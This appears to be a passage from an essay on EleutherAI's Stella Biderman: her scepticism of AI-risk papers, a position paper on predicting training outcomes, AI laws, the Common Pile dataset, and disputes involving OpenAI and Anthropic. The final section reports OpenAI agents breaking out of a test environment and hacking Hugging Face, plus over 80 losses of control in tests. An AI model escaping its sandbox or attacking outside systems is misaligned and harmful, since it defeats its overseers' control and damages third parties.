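Biderman also distrusts how people report danger. In a December 2024 post, she complained that OpenAI's definition of dangerous persuasion shifts. Persuasion was then one of the main risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, but in April 2025 the company dropped it from the list and left it to other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. A company can have good reasons to revise a definition, but if it also decides when a model is safe enough to release, outsiders need to know which definition it used to judge the model.

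In a Bluesky post on 24 July 2025, Biderman was annoyed that researchers had built careers on papers with scary headlines about AI risks that "a minor tweak to the set-up" would have made unremarkable. She added that some of the phenomena probably aren't real. She didn't name any papers, so her claims are hard to test.

Biderman's own results show that a model's performance can depend on the test set-up, since a change of layout was enough to make GPT-NeoX-20B look useless. But a result that depends on its set-up can still matter if people will use models in that set-up. The hack of Hugging Face, for example, happened to a real company. Researchers who vary the conditions and report how often the behaviour appears under each help readers judge whether the danger is likely outside the lab.

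### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman also wants more AI research to measure how a behaviour changes with its conditions. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) borrow the phrase "fix it in post" from film-making, where it means leaving a problem for the editors. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but left the model as biased as before. The paper argues that researchers should ask why training produced the behaviour.

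It proposes three abilities as signs of progress. The easiest is to predict a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it starts. Researchers can already do this for loss. The next is to notice that a training run is going wrong and change its course, for example by adjusting the data when a bias starts to appear. The hardest is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Nobody can do this even for a simple case of social bias. For example, making women a given share of the doctors in an image generator's training data doesn't make them the same share of the doctors it draws. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* comes closer, because it removes a kind of knowledge that the developers chose beforehand.

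Biderman and colleagues say that these abilities don't prove understanding. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier training runs without knowing what causes it.

The paper's most encouraging case study is memorization. The Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text seen late in training. Its first experiments found that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the prediction. The paper presents this as good science, and it probably is. A sceptic could object that improving methods until a favourite idea works is what Biderman complained about on Bluesky, but that objection is weaker because the team had put its prediction on record before the experiments.

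Even when researchers know a dataset and its order, they still can't predict which passages a large model will memorize without training it. A passage's recency and frequency don't fully explain memorization, because models seem to absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

The case study also seems to conflict with the contamination study, which Biderman co-wrote. The position paper cites evidence that models need a fair amount of repetition to memorize text word for word, while Schaeffer and colleagues found an effect from one copy and said that this might conflict with such evidence. The two findings may be compatible, because one copy lowered the loss on the test solutions but didn't raise the models' scores. The models may have retained something from the text without being able to recite it.

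The strongest objection to the programme is that companies are releasing models now, so safety researchers should reduce harm with the tools they have. The paper discusses this view as "safety pragmatism". Biderman and colleagues accept that stopgaps are often necessary and want the science to supplement them. They also point out that safeguards added after training keep failing in similar ways.

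That reply is fair, but it leaves open how to divide scarce researchers between the two and what to do if the science arrives too late. In the paper's own comparison, the Wright brothers flew long before anyone had a full theory of flight. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, waiting for a theory has become riskier. The work also needs checkpoints and training data, which only the companies have for frontier models. Unless they publish them, anyone who wants to study how such a model learned its behaviour will have to work inside one of those companies.

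## AI laws, training data and the conduct of AI companies

In October 2023, Biderman asked the US Senate to fund AI research outside AI companies. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was holding closed meetings called AI Insight Forums to help senators decide how to handle AI. In a written statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman asked for more AI funding through the Department of Energy and money for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics computing power.

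As evidence, Biderman said that the US had fallen behind in public research. Of the five largest language models anyone could download, only the smallest came from the US. No American university had led the training of a model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had trained one. EleutherAI stood to gain from this kind of funding, since it already shared a major grant on the government's largest supercomputer. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research resource in January 2024.

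The rest of the statement is mostly about secrecy. Google built a mathematics model called Minerva in 2022, but mathematicians couldn't use it. Academics who helped Google build a later system on top of it lost access when the project ended. When Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. The episode is a good example of waste, although Google could have solved most of the problem by keeping the model closed and selling access to it.

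Biderman also told the senators that safety filters on commercial models do more to make the models look safe than to make them safe. She was right that people get around the filters easily. But her statement does not discuss the main worry about open release, which is that somebody could publish the weights of a dangerous model and be unable to take them back.

She asked the forum to remember one thing: the need for clarity on copyright. She wrote that every month she spoke to another organization that wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences. A developer that publishes its training data gives copyright holders the evidence they need to sue, so the law as it stood gave developers a reason to keep their data secret.

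### The EU AI Act

EleutherAI had made a more detailed request to the European Union that July, during negotiations over the AI Act. It agreed with much of the European Parliament's draft, including the emphasis on documentation, but complained that the draft held hobbyists to the same requirements as Google. Its example was Pythia, which has 16 main models with 154 checkpoints each. That makes 2,464 models, and EleutherAI counted more than 5,000 once it included variations. Under its reading of the draft, each would need its own documentation, testing and reports, as if it were a commercial product. The draft also required environmental data about the computers used for training, but EleutherAI rents its computers, and the cloud companies keep some of that information secret.

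With five other organizations, it proposed changes to the Act in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Most importantly, the group proposed that putting a model in a public repository shouldn't by itself create duties under the Act. It also wanted a workable research exception and lighter rules for open models. The group said that AI needs oversight and clear liability, and didn't claim that openness was enough.

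The paper uses Lensa, an app that turned photos of women into sexualized pictures, as an example of what openness can do. Its model was trained on LAION-5B, a public image dataset from the German non-profit LAION, so a reporter could search the data and find images that encouraged such results. A few months after the paper came out, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in the same dataset, and LAION took it offline. Outsiders could find those links only because the dataset was public, but by then people had been downloading it for more than a year.

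The final Act came into force in August 2024 and includes exemptions for open source, as *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers can skip most of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they have to release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They don't have to publish the training data, so the Act's definition of open source is closer to open-weight than to fully open.

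The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

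EleutherAI got most of what it wanted. The Commission's guidelines treat everything after the start of a large training run as one model, so checkpoints don't each need paperwork. They also set a rough minimum of 10^23 operations for a model to count as general-purpose. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations and GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5.8 × 10^22, so both are below the minimum.

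### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, covered much larger models, those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in a letter on 8 August 2024 that the bill needed fundamental changes.

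They objected first to "reasonable assurance", the standard of safety that developers had to meet. The bill said only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. They also objected that the duty extended to "derivatives", or versions modified by other people. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over those versions. A cautious lawyer might have advised against open release, even though the bill didn't ban it.

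The letter compares this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is unfair because the bill was about catastrophes, and a word processor doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Supporters of the bill would reply that a developer who can't say whether strangers could turn its model into a weapon has a reason to keep the weights private.

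The signatories' other objections concerned who the bill would cover. They expected startups and universities to pass its computing threshold soon, and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change that threshold from 2027. But the $100 million minimum would have exempted nearly all startups and universities. The signatories' objection to the bill's definition of open source was stronger, because the definition left out many models that people can download but whose licences restrict some uses.

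Wiener told critics like these that the bill would affect almost no open-source developers. An earlier amendment had already removed developers' duty to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. A week after the letter, a committee made further changes, mostly in response to Anthropic, and Wiener accepted them. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use, and dropped the planned agency. They also made anyone who spends at least $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model responsible for the result. These changes met two of the letter's complaints and part of a third. Mozilla (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source after the legislature passed the bill on 29 August.

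Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it could give people a false sense of security. EleutherAI had objected on somewhat different grounds, that the bill asked developers to answer for what other people do.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release one. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Serious safety incidents must be reported. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it doesn't require anyone to guarantee how others will use a model. It also keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, the part the letter had praised.

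Another California law, AB 2013, affects far more developers of open models because it requires a public summary of training data even for small, free models. New York's RAISE Act adds duties for the largest developers from January 2027. Congress has passed no general safety law for people who publish model weights.

### The Common Pile

Data disclosure rules matter less to a developer with nothing to hide. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its collaborators released the Common Pile v0.1, about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, roughly ten times the size of the original Pile. They included only text in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose if they meet conditions such as crediting the author. The Creative Commons attribution licence and common software licences such as the MIT licence qualify, but Creative Commons licences that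 forbid commercial use or changes don't.

The sources include research papers, government documents, old books, code and transcripts of openly licensed videos. Checking that a licence is real is the hard part, since people often upload other people's work and label it free to use. The group left out sources whose labels it couldn't trust.

It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation but on a lot of unlicensed text. Comma did relatively well on tests of coding and exam-style knowledge, and worse on some tests of common sense. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, did much better, but a post that Biderman reposted on Bluesky points out that it was trained on 36 trillion tokens,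 18 times as many as the 2-trillion-token Comma model.

Finished models can differ in both the quality and the amount of their training data, so the group also trained small identical models on different datasets to separate the two. According to another repost from that June, text from the Common Pile did better than earlier openly licensed collections and as well as the original Pile, but worse than FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. So unlicensed web text still had an advantage at equal size, and there is much more of it.

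OpenAI told Britain's House of Lords, in evidence published in January 2024, that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. That claim confuses copyrighted material with unlicensed material. Most openly licensed text is also under copyright, but its owners have given permission to use it. Comma proves that a developer can make a useful model without unlicensed text. But it matched models that were then about two years old, so it doesn't show that anybody could build a frontier model this way. Training on 2 trillion tokens already meant repeating some of the sources many times. A developer who wanted 36 trillion would have to buy licences, generate text with other models, or persuade many more people to publish openly.

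Publishing work under an open licence isn't the same as consenting to AI training. Someone who put an attribution licence on a blog in 2010 agreed to let strangers reuse it, but almost certainly wasn't thinking about language models.

EleutherAI used to be much more relaxed about consent. The original Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, which its host removed in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The Pile paper used a loose standard of consent, counting authors as consenting if they couldn't reasonably assume that their text would stay out of research. In October 2025 Biderman said that she no longer stood by everything the paper had said about consent. The Common Pile is more convincing evidence of a change of mind than her statement, because it took years of work and is a worse dataset than FineWeb.

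### Age prediction, the Pentagon and the Hugging Face hack

Biderman is less patient with companies than with legislators. Under its new "teen safety" programme, OpenAI planned to estimate from people's behaviour in ChatGPT whether they were under 18, and to give those who were a more restricted version. On 18 September 2025, she wrote on Bluesky that the programme repeated "the same lies" that companies and governments had told since the internet began. She predicted that it wouldn't make children safer and said it "will suppress individual liberty and promote censorship."

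OpenAI was under pressure at the time. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Altman said that month that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and would treat users as minors when it was unsure of their age. Adults might have to show ID in some cases, which he admitted was a loss of privacy but thought was worth it.

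The privacy part of Biderman's complaint is strong. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, so if the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, about seven million people would have to prove their age or accept the restricted version. A month earlier, Biderman had reposted a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that you can't replace the details on a driver's licence after a leak the way you can replace a credit card number. But it's hard to call the policy a lie when the company's head had openly described the trade-off. Whether the policy makes teenagers safer is a factual question that Biderman doesn't try to answer in the post. At least eight states have since sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults, which suggests the problem was real but is little evidence of whether age prediction helps.

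Biderman's opinion of Anthropic fell in 2026 over its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Many people admired the refusal, but Sanders and Schneier called it a strategic decision that let Anthropic present itself as the trustworthy AI company. In their Guardian article, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't bet that the Pentagon* (2026) summarizes, they also warned against assuming that either side was acting in the public interest.

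Anthropic's account gives some support to both views. Anthropic says that the military already used Claude extensively, including for operational planning and cyber operations, and that the company gave up several hundred million dollars to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So it was objecting to two uses, not to military work in general. It said it refused fully autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough, a reason that could stop applying as models improve. Still, a refusal can be right and also help a company's image, and Anthropic risked losing a large customer over this one.

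In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. After OpenAI admitted this on 21 July, Biderman predicted that the company would face effectively no sanction.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, didn't sue OpenAI. He asked it to publish the records of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent 16 questions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A lawsuit followed later that month, which OpenAI called meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. A coalition of 15 states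 also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

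None of this had led to a reported fine or court ruling by mid-November, so Biderman's prediction was holding, but four months is early for a case like this. The size of any fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is effectively no sanction for a company of its size. If each misled user counted, the fine could be enormous. California also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state objects to and change how it operates. An order that forced OpenAI to test its models differently would count against the prediction even if the fine were small.
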